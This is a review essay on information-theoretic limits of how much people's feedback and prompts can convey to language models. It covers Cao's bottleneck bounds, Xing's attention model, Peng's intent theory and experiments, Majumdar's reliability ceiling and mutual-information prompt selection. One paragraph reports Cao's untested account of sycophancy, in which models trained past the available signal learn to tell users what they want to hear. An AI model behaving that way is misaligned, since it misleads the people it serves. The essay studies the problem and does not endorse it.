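Developers often train a language model on people's judgments of its answers, such as which of two answers is better. Cao treats the person who gives this feedback as a channel with two stages. In a context $S$, what people truly want, $U$, shapes the person's internal judgment, $H$, which the person then expresses as feedback, $Y$. The learner has access only to the feedback and the context.

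Each stage has a capacity, which is the most information that any permitted way of judging, or of expressing a judgment, can pass on. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot contain more information than the narrower stage lets through:

$$I(U;Y\mid S)\ \le\ \bar C,\qquad \bar C=\mathbb E_S\big[\min\{C_{\text{judging}}(S),\,C_{\text{expressing}}(S)\}\big].$$

This limit is cautious because the best way of judging and the best way of expressing may not be compatible. Cao expects judging to be the usual bottleneck, citing research in economics and psychology on how people simplify problems. But a choice between two answers can express at most 1 bit, so if a judgment preserves 3 bits about what the person wants, expression is the bottleneck.

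For the lower bound, Cao considers $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own correct action. The loss is between 0 and 1. Any action that does not suit a target has a loss of at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$ for that target, while the correct action has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. The same argument as before gives

$$R\ \ge\ (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left[1-\frac{\bar C+\log 2}{\log M}\right]_+ .$$

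How much this floor matters in practice depends on the loss. Suppose the learner has to reproduce a person's ranking of ten items, and the loss is the fraction of the 45 pairs that it puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings. If the feedback conveys 5 bits, the learner gets the ranking wrong at least 72 percent of the time. But a wrong ranking may have only one pair out of order, so the guaranteed average loss is only 1.6 percent.

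Rearranging the bound gives the minimum capacity needed to keep risk at a given level. With 1,024 targets and a loss of 1 for every mistake, an error rate of 10 percent requires at least 8 bits. With about a million targets, it requires at least 17. Cao infers that aligning a system with many people's differing values will require feedback that conveys proportionally more information.

Cao pairs this floor with an upper bound from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes, which limits how far a system's average loss on new cases can exceed its loss on the training data. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

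$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,Q)+\log(1/\tau)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples. Here $Q$ is a distribution over possible models that the developer fixes before training, and $P$ is the distribution after training. The more the data have moved the learner, the larger the divergence and the weaker the guarantee. Cao proves that the expected divergence is at most $m\bar C$ plus some further terms, and concludes that one capacity governs both the floor and the ceiling.

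This connection is of limited use. After the substitution, $m$ cancels, and the square root is at least $\sqrt{\bar C/2}$, with $\bar C$ in nats. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the upper bound rules nothing out once $\bar C$ reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. For 1,024 targets and 5 bits of feedback, the two bounds together allow any error rate from 40 to 100 percent. The actual divergence may be far below $m\bar C$, and the original inequality can then be informative, but it does not use the capacity. Cao also notes that the two bounds apply to different kinds of loss unless the training loss matches the true loss in a particular way and the data come from the same set of $M$ targets.

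The framework also suggests an explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Some of the information a model absorbs from its training data is about what people want, and $\bar C$ limits how much of this there is. The rest reflects quirks of the feedback. Once the model has absorbed all the available information about what people want, further training can fit only the quirks. The explanation is plausible, but Cao offers it as an interpretation and does not test it.

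### Whether more labels lower the floor

The lower bound does not include the number of labels (individual pieces of feedback), so Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the error below it. In the model, however, each target comes with only one label, so extra labels are about other targets. For example, a thousand patients' pain ratings do not show how much pain the next patient is in.

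Developers usually want to learn one fixed thing, such as a standard for good answers, from many labels. Scarlett and Cevher state that when labels are independent given the target, the information in all of them together is at most the sum of the information in each. The floor for $n$ labels therefore has $n\bar C$ in place of $\bar C$. If there are 1,024 possible standards and each label conveys half a bit, the floor on the error rate is 85 percent with one label, 40 percent with ten and zero with eighteen.

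A fixed limit still applies if all the labels express the same judgment. Someone who has misread an answer will keep misreporting its quality however many times a developer asks, and the labels together cannot contain more information than the judgment did. The claim about labels therefore holds when they repeat one judgment, but not when they come from independent judgments of the same thing.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyzes the case of many labels about one fixed reward, the score that a training process assigns to each answer. A person compares two answers whose true rewards differ by $g$. The odds of choosing the first answer follow

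$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{first})}{\Pr(\text{second})}=\eta+\beta g,$$

where $\beta$ is the attention the person gives to the difference and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Xing derives a floor of the same form as Cao's, but with a sum over all labels in place of the fixed capacity. The sum grows with every label to which the person pays attention.

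It may grow very slowly. With no default tendency, determining which answer is better with an error rate of at most $p$ takes at least $4(1-2p)^2/(\beta g)^2$ labels. If $\beta g$ is 0.1, people choose the better answer 52.5 percent of the time, and an error rate of at most 5 percent takes at least 324 labels. Reducing attention to a tenth of its level raises that minimum to 32,400. With no attention, people are equally likely to choose either answer, so no number of labels is enough.

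Xing also identifies errors that more data cannot repair, caused by distortion rather than limited capacity. The labels reveal only the combination $\eta+\beta g$. An even split may mean that the answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices, and more votes of the same kind cannot show which. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose correctly in every pair. But the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others, so the standard method, which fits one score per answer to all the votes, places B above A even with unlimited data.

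A single score per answer also cannot represent cyclical votes, such as when A's results against B and B's results against C imply that A should do better against C than it does. Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing cautions that combining different prompts and voters could also produce cycles, so the result does not show that limited attention is the cause.

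### Where the limit on information comes from

In most applications of Fano's inequality, researchers derive the limit on information from the problem. In the standard method, as Scarlett and Cevher describe it, one chooses a set of cases that are hard to tell apart, applies Fano's inequality, and calculates how much the data can reveal about which case is true. In *Optimality guarantees for distributed statistical estimation* (2014), for instance, the data pass through a message of limited length, and one of Shannon's theorems converts that length into a limit on information. The equivalent for prompts would be an estimate of how much information typed text can carry.

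Mguni and colleagues skip this last calculation. They define the permitted ways of prompting as those that convey at most $B$ bits, and prove the floor for those. They do give a reason to expect some limit. Users tend to keep to familiar wording, which they model as a penalty for departing from a standard distribution of prompts. A user who minimizes the loss plus this penalty conveys a finite amount of information.

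But a finite limit isn't enough for a floor, because information about which of $K$ tasks the user wants can never exceed $\log K$ anyway. The theorem gives a positive floor only if $B$ is more than 1 bit below $\log K$, and the penalty doesn't ensure this. The penalty also limits an average over all tasks, whereas the theorem requires a limit within the chosen set. If the set makes up a tenth of all requests, an overall average of 1 bit allows 10 bits within the set, enough to identify any of 1,024 tasks.

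Mguni and colleagues also state the result the other way around. For any system with a fixed $B$, some family of tasks is too large. This is true of every finite means of communication, and it becomes a practical problem only if people often want things from such a large family. As $K$ grows, the family usually has to include rarer tasks, and if all its tasks have to be equally likely, their combined share $\alpha$ may be very small.

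Both papers call their limit a capacity, but it is not Shannon's, since the source stays fixed and the sender's behavior varies. For Mguni and colleagues, it is the most information that any permitted way of prompting conveys about the task:

$$\sup_{p(c\mid\theta)\in\mathcal A} I(\theta;c)\ \text{ for a fixed } p(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the class of permitted ways of prompting. Cao says openly in a remark that the capacities in *The Alignment Bottleneck* depend on the given source and involve no maximum over inputs, and compares them to the quantities in rate-distortion theory.

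The figure therefore depends on what people want. If 99 percent of a clinic's patients need one treatment and the rest need another, the entropy of the task is only 0.08 bits. The "capacity" of their prompts can't be higher than that, even if each patient writes ten pages. So a low figure may reflect predictable requests rather than a weakness of language.

The figure also depends on which ways of writing are permitted. If users may write anything, and there are at least as many possible prompts as tasks, they can give each task its own prompt. The capacity then equals the entropy of the tasks, and there is no floor if the system preserves what users write. Establishing a positive floor therefore requires evidence about how people write, or about what systems lose when they interpret prompts. Neither paper contains an experiment, and Cao lists measuring capacity as a priority for future work.

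## The view that the loss lies in what the user leaves out

The office worker who typed "Write the sales report" could have added "for the third quarter". Those four words would have identified the right report, and neither the text box nor the English language prevented the worker from adding them. On this view, the answer is limited by what the user leaves out, and how much the prompt could have carried hardly matters. Gang Peng's *Intent Signal Theory* develops the argument most fully. Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a related case by defining a ceiling on what any model can achieve when the prompt leaves part of the answer open. Both arguments use the data-processing inequality correctly, but they run into difficulties when they move from missing information to wrong answers.

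### A report for one of eight audiences

Suppose the worker names the topic and the quarter but does not mention who will read the report. There are eight possible audiences, including the board, the sales team and the company's bank, and each needs a different version. The worker types the same words whichever audience the report is for, so the prompt carries no information about the audience. By the data-processing inequality, the response carries none either:

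$$I(\text{audience};\text{response})\le I(\text{audience};\text{prompt})=0.$$

This covers anything the model might do between reading and answering, such as reasoning at length, comparing several drafts or rewriting the prompt.

How often the model writes for the right audience depends on how likely each audience is. If all eight are equally likely, 3 bits are missing, and any model will be right one time in eight, whether it always writes for the board or picks an audience at random.

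Now suppose that 90 percent of such reports are for the board and the other seven audiences share the rest equally. Then only about 0.75 bits are missing. A model that knows the board is the usual audience can always write for the board and be right 90 percent of the time. A model that picks an audience at random according to these odds is right about 81 percent of the time. The worker omitted the same detail in both cases, but the omission causes far fewer errors when the model can predict what is missing.

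A good default gives the wrong version every time to users who are writing for someone other than the board, and the average does not show this.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) applies the same reasoning to numerical records summarized in words. It uses a slightly sharper form of Fano's inequality to find a minimum error rate for any model that works from the summary. For eight equally likely audiences, the minimum is 71 percent, while the actual error rate is 87.5 percent. When there is a 90 percent chance that the audience is the board, the inequality gives no useful minimum, although the default still fails one time in ten.

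All three authors have ties to the company Duo Dimensio, and they argue for building models on numerical records instead of text. They accept that a user can often avoid the loss by putting the records in the prompt, but say that a large organization's records do not fit. This limit does not affect the worker, who needs to add only the words "for the board".

### Peng's account of a partly stated intent

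Peng distinguishes the user's intent, a proxy for it, the prompt and the output, which discussions of prompting often confuse. Nobody but the user can observe the intent, so researchers replace it with the proxy, a written list of what the user wants that they can score item by item. The prompt contains some of these items, and the model produces the output from the prompt. The theory assumes that the user has a fixed intent before writing anything.

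Each item $i$ on the list has a weight $w_i$ for its importance to the task, and the weights add up to 1. With $m_i=1$ if the prompt includes the item and $m_i=0$ if it does not, the encoding loss is

$$L=1-\sum_i w_i m_i.$$

In Peng's example, a user types "Write a competitive analysis for our product" and receives a polished analysis of the consumer market, although the product is for business customers. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the task, 0.3 for the market, 0.2 for the audience and 0.1 for the tone. The prompt includes only the task, so the loss is 0.6.

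Peng then scores the output in two ways. The structural score counts every item the output fills in at all, while the fidelity score counts only those filled in as the user meant. An analysis that covers some market, addresses some audience and adopts some tone gets a structural score of 1. If only two of the four items, the task and the tone, match the user's intent, its fidelity score is 0.5. Peng's main claim is that models often combine high structural scores with lower fidelity scores because they fill gaps with common defaults, and that an overall quality rating then does not reveal the problem.

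Whether a default works depends on whether the missing item is public, meaning predictable from patterns in the training data, or private, meaning specific to the user. The division varies with the task and the model, so an item that is private for a small model can be public for a larger one.

None of these scores is measured in bits, and the encoding loss does not depend on how predictable an item is. In the example, leaving out the audience adds 0.2 to the loss whether the model could have guessed it nine times in ten or one time in eight.

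### The theorem of irreversible loss

The formal core of the theory is a theorem about a single missing item, with the intended value $v$. It has three assumptions:

- The model has only the prompt and what it learned in training, with no memory of the user, no retrieved documents and no earlier turns.
- The prompt does not state the item.
- The item is private, meaning that the rest of the prompt $P$ and the trained model $M$ together provide almost no information about $v$ at the level of detail the user needs.

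For any procedure $g$ that produces an output, the data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(v;\,g(P,M))\le I(v;\,P,M)\approx 0.$$

Peng concludes that no model can recover the value "beyond generic substitution", which means putting a plausible default in its place.

The theorem is valid, but its third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. If the prompt and the model provide almost no information about the audience, it is no surprise that nobody can work out the audience from them. The inequality extends this result to every possible way of processing the prompt, so a user cannot fix the omission by choosing a model that does more computation. The theorem takes as given which items are private, although that is the hard question.

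The formula also does not distinguish private items from public ones. A trained model is the same for every user, so it carries no information about what a particular user wants. If the worker's prompt is also the same for every audience, the mutual information is zero, both when the audiences are equally likely and when nine reports in ten are for the board. In the second case, the audience is what Peng means by a public item, yet it satisfies the formal condition for a private one. To capture the distinction, the third assumption would have to require that much uncertainty remains about the item, or that the best guess is usually wrong.

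Peng concludes that larger models cannot close the private gap. A larger model may learn better defaults, which turns some private items into public ones, but it still cannot recover items that are truly individual. This conclusion is largely true by definition, because anything a better model recovers no longer counts as private. Researchers can test it only if they decide which items are private before they run the model, as Peng proposes for one future experiment.

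The first assumption also rules out many ordinary uses of AI systems. A system that can open last quarter's report may find the name of the audience on its cover, and one that remembers the worker may know that they report to the board. The theorem also does not cover exchanges with a second turn, although answers to a model's questions do not always help. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested how well models identify hidden goals, and the prompt that worked best overall did not include answers to the models' questions.

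Peng states these exceptions openly, but they undercut the practical conclusion that failures due to omission originate with the user and that no improvement to the model can address them. Giving the system access to the worker's files, or getting it to ask who the report is for, would address them without a better first prompt.

### Removing one part of a prompt at a time

Peng cites four experimental studies as support. They all use a scheme for writing prompts under eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Peng is the sole author of the theory and all four studies, created the scheme, and co-founded a company that develops software for writing such prompts. Peng declares this interest and calls for independent replication.

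The most direct test is in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026). Peng wrote full prompts for 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical writing. For each task, models answered the full prompt and seven versions that each lacked one heading other than "what". Six models answered in Chinese and three each in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs. Another copy of DeepSeek-V3, one of the tested models, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and a fidelity score from 0 to 1, which measured agreement with the full prompt.

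Some outputs received the top overall score but a fidelity score below 0.8, meaning they looked finished but missed part of what the full prompt asked for. These made up 25.7 percent of outputs in Chinese and 58.6 percent of the 634 outputs with complete scores in English. However, the judge gave the top overall score to 84.7 percent of all the Chinese outputs, so part of the result may reflect a lenient judge.

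Two people then rated 60 of the outputs. They gave an average of 3.12 to the 25 outputs with top overall scores but low fidelity, compared with the judge's 5.0. This 1.88-point gap overstates the effect of omission because the raters were stricter in general. They gave an average of 3.90 both to outputs from full prompts, which the judge had scored at 4.90, and to outputs with high fidelity. Low fidelity might therefore account for a difference of about 0.8 points. The two raters, who were collaborators on the research, also agreed on overall scores hardly more often than chance would predict. They agreed more on fidelity, and their fidelity scores matched the judge's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70.

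Another result fits the theory badly. If models fill gaps with generic content, removing a heading should leave the structure intact and reduce fidelity. Peng tested whether removal reduced each score and found support for a reduction in structure in 78 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the language, but for a reduction in fidelity in only 0 to 22 percent. Peng takes this as confirmation that models restore structure without restoring fidelity, but taken at face value, the figures suggest the opposite.

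Peng also classified each missing heading as public if the fidelity score was at least 0.7 without it. By this measure, which Peng admits is partly circular, 31.5 percent of cases were public. Travel tasks had the highest share, at 51 percent, compared with 23 percent for business and 21 percent for technical tasks. Models restored the audience heading least often, which fits the example of the eight audiences. But removing a private heading reduced the fidelity score by only 0.06 on average.

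Two of the six tested models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also judged which headings were predictable, using only the task titles and subject areas. Their judgments correlated only weakly (0.16) with what the tested models recovered. For example, the models recovered the "where" heading in 85 percent of travel cases, although it was judged predictable in only 10 percent. Peng suggests that almost any sensible default earns partial credit there. If so, the test does not measure whether a model has worked out what the user wanted.

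A deeper problem is that the full prompt, the standard of comparison, stands in for an intent that no actual user had. The one full prompt that Peng prints came from the company's platform. It is a request for a guide to New York for first-time and returning tourists, solo travelers, couples, families and groups of friends. Omitting this audience loses very little, because it includes nearly every tourist.

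The experiment also cannot measure how many bits are missing. Each task has only one intended audience, so there is no distribution of audiences from which to calculate uncertainty. Measuring the loss would require many users who type the same words but want different things.

### Whether fuller prompts gave better results

The other three studies compare short prompts with structured ones. If most of the loss comes from what users leave out, prompts that state more should produce outputs closer to the user's intent. DeepSeek-V3, again the judge, scored how closely the outputs matched that intent from 1 to 5.

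*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) collected 540 outputs in Chinese from three models on 60 tasks. Structured prompts scored 4.61 on average and short ones 4.34. The advantage was large for business analysis, at 0.9 standard deviations, but short prompts did better for travel planning, by about 0.5. The theory predicts that extra detail will matter less for travel, where defaults work well, but it does not explain why the detail would lower the scores.

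The pattern did not hold in English or Japanese, which Peng (2026) added in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* for a total of 2,160 outputs. Short prompts scored higher than handwritten structured prompts in both English (4.49 to 4.23) and Japanese (4.64 to 4.44). Yet *Intent Signal Theory* cites this study as evidence that structured prompts do better in all three languages.

The scores are hard to interpret in either direction because nobody recorded the users' intent independently of their prompts. The judge scored the output of a short prompt against a guess at what the user probably wanted, and the output of a structured prompt against the details in that prompt. The standard was therefore vaguer for short prompts, while long prompts gave the judge more to look for in the output.

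The same study shows that omission cannot be the whole problem, because the model sometimes made poor use of a prompt even when the user had left nothing out. Some prompts gave the details as JSON, a data format that programs use to exchange information. Rewriting those details as ordinary headings raised the English score from 2.45 to 4.23 without adding to what the user had specified. Emphasis can also matter. In a smaller experiment within the ablation study, Peng kept all eight headings but swapped the weights of the most and least important ones, and average fidelity fell from 0.97 to 0.75.

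In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, a language model expanded a one-sentence request into a full structured prompt without further input from the user. Across three other models, these expanded prompts scored 4.93, compared with 4.46 for the original sentences. By the data-processing inequality, the expansion cannot contain more information about the user's intent than the sentence did, so the improvement must have another source. The longer prompt may have helped the models use the information they had, or the added defaults may have matched what the judge considered a likely intent. Both explanations are compatible with the theorem, and neither involves recovering information that only the user had.

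In the same study, 50 people tried a task of their own with a short prompt, then with an expanded version, and finally with the expanded version after they had corrected it. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 to 4.04 out of 5. Only the last step allowed users to add information, and it accounted for less than half of the gain. Most participants (82 percent) needed to change no more than two of the eight headings, which suggests that much of what people leave out is either predictable or unimportant to them. But everyone did the same task three times in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement, as Peng acknowledges.

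Peng describes the link to information theory as an analogy and notes that the experiments do not compute any information-theoretic quantities. The experiments show that some outputs miss details of a specification and that more detailed prompts sometimes help, but not how much of the gap between intent and output comes from what the user leaves out.

### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar starts from the answer instead of the intent. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the target output, which is the answer that would be right for this user on this occasion. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the target that the prompt removes:

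$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

A model's output $\hat Y$ depends on the target $Y$ only through the prompt $X$, so the data-processing inequality gives $I(\hat Y;Y)\le I(X;Y)$. Therefore no model, whatever its size or design, can convey more than a fraction $R^*$ of the information in the target.

Suppose the company produces eight reports, each in a version for each of eight audiences. If all 64 versions are equally likely, the target has an entropy of 6 bits. A prompt that names the report but not the audience supplies 3 of those bits, so the ceiling $R^*$ is 0.5. If the worker adds that the report is for someone inside the company, and this rules out half the audiences, $R^*$ rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Naming the audience raises it to 1.

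Majumdar divides the missing share in two. Some relevant context, $C_r$, exists and could reach the model through a better prompt, a document search or another tool. The remaining context, $C_u$, is subjective, and Majumdar holds that nobody could specify it even in principle. The gap is then

$$1-R^*=\frac{I(C_r;Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}+\frac{I(C_u;Y\mid X,C_r)}{H(Y)}.$$

Arithmetic has neither kind of gap, because the question determines the answer. Code with an ambiguous specification has a resolvable gap, which clarification can close. Creative writing, in Majumdar's view, has a subjective gap that never closes. Majumdar proves that extra context about $C_r$ can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap.

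The equation also requires that the prompt and all the context together determine a single target. If two titles for the worker's report would still be equally good, and the target contains one of them at random, neither term includes the remaining uncertainty about which title it contains.

This framework improves on Peng's weights because it accounts for predictability. It also treats missing context as something the system can often obtain, so a gap need not be the user's fault. But the word "reliability" wrongly suggests that $R^*$ is a success rate.

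### A low ceiling can go with a high success rate

In the earlier case, nine reports in ten are for the board. With eight equally likely topics, the target has an entropy of 3.75 bits and the prompt supplies 3, so $R^*$ is 0.8. The default is right 90 percent of the time. If the company produced reports on only one topic, only the audience would be in doubt. The prompt would then provide no information about the target, and $R^*$ would be zero, but the default would still be right 90 percent of the time. If the eight audiences were equally likely, $R^*$ would also be zero, but the success rate would be 12.5 percent.

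A ceiling of zero is thus compatible with both very good and very poor performance, because the ceiling measures how much the output can vary with what the user wants, and a good default succeeds without varying. An output can also reach the ceiling and still be wrong every time, as with the system that always delivered the next report on the list.

Users also seldom need one exact output. Majumdar notes that many different programs can pass the same tests, and suggests treating equivalent programs as one answer. The same step can remove the gap for creative writing. If a user asks for a birthday poem and would be happy with any of a million poems, the uncertainty about which one they wanted does not matter in practice.

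For the chance of producing an acceptable output, Majumdar derives a separate bound. Let $N$ be the largest number of possible targets that a single output could satisfy. For outputs of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, the failure rate is at least

$$\frac{H(Y)-\log(2N)}{L\log|V|}-R^*.$$

The numerator is the entropy of the target minus an allowance for there being several acceptable answers. The denominator is the largest entropy that a text of this length could have. Because real texts are far more predictable than random strings of tokens, the fraction is usually small. A report of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can have an entropy of at most about 8,300 bits. If the actual targets have 1,000 bits, the fraction is at most 0.12, and the bound is positive only if $R^*$ is smaller than the fraction. For the 64 versions of the worker's report, the fraction is below 0.001 and $R^*$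 is 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual failure rate with equally likely audiences is 87.5 percent.

### Context that nobody can supply

The formula for the subjective gap treats subjective context, $C_u$, as a random variable, which takes some value on each occasion with some probability. But Majumdar says subjective context has no fixed value, since the right answer depends on the reader, the cultural moment or taste. If $C_u$ does have a value on each occasion, a person who knew it could supply it, which would make the gap resolvable, and without one the formula can't compute an average.

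Readers' tastes differ, so a model that has not been told who will read a poem cannot predict which poem will please. A probability distribution can describe this uncertainty, but the uncertainty shrinks once the model is told who the reader is. Majumdar lists a user's style preferences as resolvable context but does not count aesthetic judgments as resolvable.

People may also have preferences they cannot put into words. Vandeventer and colleagues cite experiments in which some people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. They interpret the results as showing that even experienced tasters often did little better than chance. If prompts about taste have the same problem, asking users to write more will not help much. The loss then comes from the limits of description, as the capacity view holds, and not from details the user could easily have included.

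Majumdar looks for signs of a subjective gap in published benchmark scores. The method is adapted from work on when benchmarks stop separating the best models. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the difference between the highest and fifth-highest scores is small relative to a measure of statistical error. Saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to perfect. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were highly saturated, but most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum. Some question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions had also leveled off far below a perfect score. Majumdar reads this as a sign that writing tasks contain context no model can resolve.

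The index makes saturation easy to find, however. It is

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\frac{(s_1-s_5)^2\,\sqrt n}{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions. An ordinary standard error would put $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$. On a test of 1,000 questions, top scores of 80 and 75 percent give an index of 0.80, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be below 0.001, the least saturated category. The same scores on a test of 100 questions give 0.93, so small benchmarks look more saturated than large ones.

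Even a real plateau has other possible causes. The best models may have similar training, the judges may be unable to tell good writing from very good writing, or no judge may ever give a perfect mark. Majumdar also took the scores for one of the writing benchmarks from a public leaderboard in April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Five models with similar scores in one month are weak evidence that no later model can score higher.

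## The view that information measures are useful tools without a theory of intent

Nobody can directly measure how uncertain a receiver is about what a user wants, so Mguni and colleagues assumed a limit on the information in prompts, and Peng replaced the user's intent with a written specification. A language model's answers are easier to study, because a researcher can send the same prompt a hundred times and calculate the entropy of the answers. Several groups use entropy and mutual information to choose between wordings of a prompt, work out why answers vary, or shorten long prompts. They can do this without knowing how many bits of intent a person can convey. The measures help with these tasks, but they mostly describe the model's answers, and a model can answer very consistently without giving users what they wanted.

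### Choosing a template without an answer key

Suppose a company wants a language model to sort thousands of restaurant reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. It needs a template, the fixed wording that surrounds each review, and small changes in that wording can greatly change the model's accuracy. The usual way to choose a template is to test several on reviews that people have already labeled. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs no labels and picks the template with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers.

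People first write a varied set of templates and check on a few inputs that the model produces answers of the expected kind. They then put each of $N$ unlabeled inputs into each template and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Different spellings of an answer, such as "yes" and "YES", count as one answer. The method ignores tokens that do not begin any permitted answer and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $p_i$ is the resulting distribution for input $i$, the estimate is

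$$\hat I = H\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\right)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i).$$

The first term is large when the model uses all the answers about equally often across the inputs, and the second is small when the model puts most of its probability on one answer for each input. The table applies the formula to four imaginary templates, each tried on one favorable and one unfavorable review.

| Template | Probability of "favorable" for the favorable review | Probability of "favorable" for the unfavorable review | Estimate in bits |
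|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Hesitant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The estimate correctly ranks the clear template above the hesitant and one-sided ones. But the reversed template, like the system that swapped the labels, scores as high as the clear one despite getting nearly every review wrong.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, with 20 templates and 500 inputs for each. The tasks included answering questions about a passage, filling in a missing word and judging the tone of film reviews. On the largest of their eight models, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the chosen template beat the average template on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three of them. On average, it closed 90 percent of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one. Two unlabeled inputs were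 enough to choose a template far better than average. With so few examples, the method also did better than choosing by accuracy on the same number of labeled inputs, although choosing by accuracy often did better with more labeled inputs.

The method was less reliable with smaller models. On two of the datasets, hardly any template did better than chance, so the method had few good templates to find. On the other six, it chose an above-average template 83 percent of the time across all the models. A misleading template with a high score could also spoil the choice, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five highest-scoring templates. This did at least as well as combining all 20 on all but one dataset, with a quarter of the computation. All eight models were trained only to continue text, before developers routinely trained models to follow requests, so the figures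 may not apply to current models.

*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) later used 13 tasks to compare several rival selection rules that also rely on a model's answer probabilities. It found that each rule is a variant of maximizing mutual information. The best existing rule chose prompts that performed 87.8 percent as well as the best available prompt. Combining the variants in new ways raised this to 95.0 percent, and also correcting for biases in the model's answer probabilities raised it to 96.9 percent.

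These percentages are on a different scale from the 90 percent that Sorensen and colleagues found. If the average template is right 60 percent of the time and the best 80 percent, going 90 percent of the way from average to best means an accuracy of 78 percent. Reaching 90 percent of the best accuracy means only 72 percent, and a template chosen at random would already reach 75 percent of the best on average.

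### Why a high score usually goes with accuracy

Sorensen and colleagues expected the method to work partly because they had reason to think GPT-3 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 60 percent probability were right about 60 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated model's near-certain answers are nearly always right, which rules out the reversed template. But its average prediction also matches the true share of favorable reviews under every template, so only the second term of the estimate can separate good templates from bad. The first term is useful for real models, which are imperfectly calibrated, because it penalizes templates that push a model toward one answer.

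This penalty can favor a worse template when one label is correct much more often than the other. If 90 percent of the reviews are favorable, a template with which the model labels every review correctly and with certainty scores only 0.47 bits. A template with which it labels half the reviews favorable and half unfavorable, also with certainty, scores 1 bit, although at least 40 percent of its labels are wrong.

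A second argument in the paper uses the data-processing inequality. Filling in a template cannot add information about the input, so each template gives a lower bound on the information between input and answer, and the highest-scoring template gives the tightest bound. But "answer" here means the model's own answer, which changes with the template, so the bounds are on different quantities. The argument would work if "answer" meant the correct label, which is the same for every template.

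The method also relies on people to supply the intent. Everyone who wrote a template knew the task, so the candidates differed only in how they expressed it. As with the formula of Song and colleagues, the intent stays the same across reviews, so the score cannot measure how well a template expresses it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy. On one of their datasets, a template that scored 4.965 bits was 80 percent accurate, while one that scored 4.950 bits was 82 percent accurate.

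### Four reasons why answers vary

A model may give different answers to the same prompt because the prompt is vague, but there are other possible reasons. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, try to separate them. They describe a language model as doing three things in order. It forms a reading $T$ of the task from the prompt $P$, settles on the content $S$ of an answer, and puts that content into words, which gives the answer $A$. They then prove that

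$$H(A\mid P)\ \le\ H(T\mid P)+H(S\mid T)+H(A\mid S).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty due to underspecification, such as when "Write the sales report" omits the quarter. The second reflects the quality of the model, which may get different totals from the same sales figures. The third comes both from tasks with no fixed answer, such as naming the result of a coin toss, and from the different ways most answers can be worded, for example with "sales" or "revenue".

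The right-hand side is an upper bound on the entropy of the answers, so its terms need not add up to that entropy. Suppose the office worker has not said which of eight equally likely audiences the report is for, and the model chooses between two synonyms at random. Underspecification contributes 3 bits and rewording 1 bit, so the bound is 4 bits. But if the model writes the same report for every audience, apart from the synonym, the entropy of its answers is only 1 bit. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the prompt was fairly clear.

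According to the theorem, the entropy of the answers also strictly decreases as the prompt becomes more informative. In general, this can hold only on average. In the earlier example, where nine reports in ten are for the board, the uncertainty about the audience is 0.75 bits. If the worker adds that the report is not for the board, seven equally likely audiences remain and the uncertainty rises to 2.8 bits, even though the worker has supplied useful information. The average still falls, to 0.28 bits, because in nine cases out of ten the worker would instead confirm that the report is for the board, leaving no uncertainty.

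The proof of the strict decrease also has a gap. It treats $H(A\mid P)$ as the average uncertainty that remains once the reading $T$ is known, which leaves out the uncertainty about the reading. The gap is easy to repair if the short prompt and the longer one are two stages in learning about a single answer. The extra text then lowers the entropy by exactly the information it carries about the answer, which is never negative. With a real model, however, the two entropies come from separate sets of answers, one for each prompt. A model that always writes for the board when the prompt names no audience shows no uncertainty about the audience. If the worker then adds "for someone outside the company", the answers may vary between the bank and other outside readers, which raises the entropy.

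### What happens when researchers remove information

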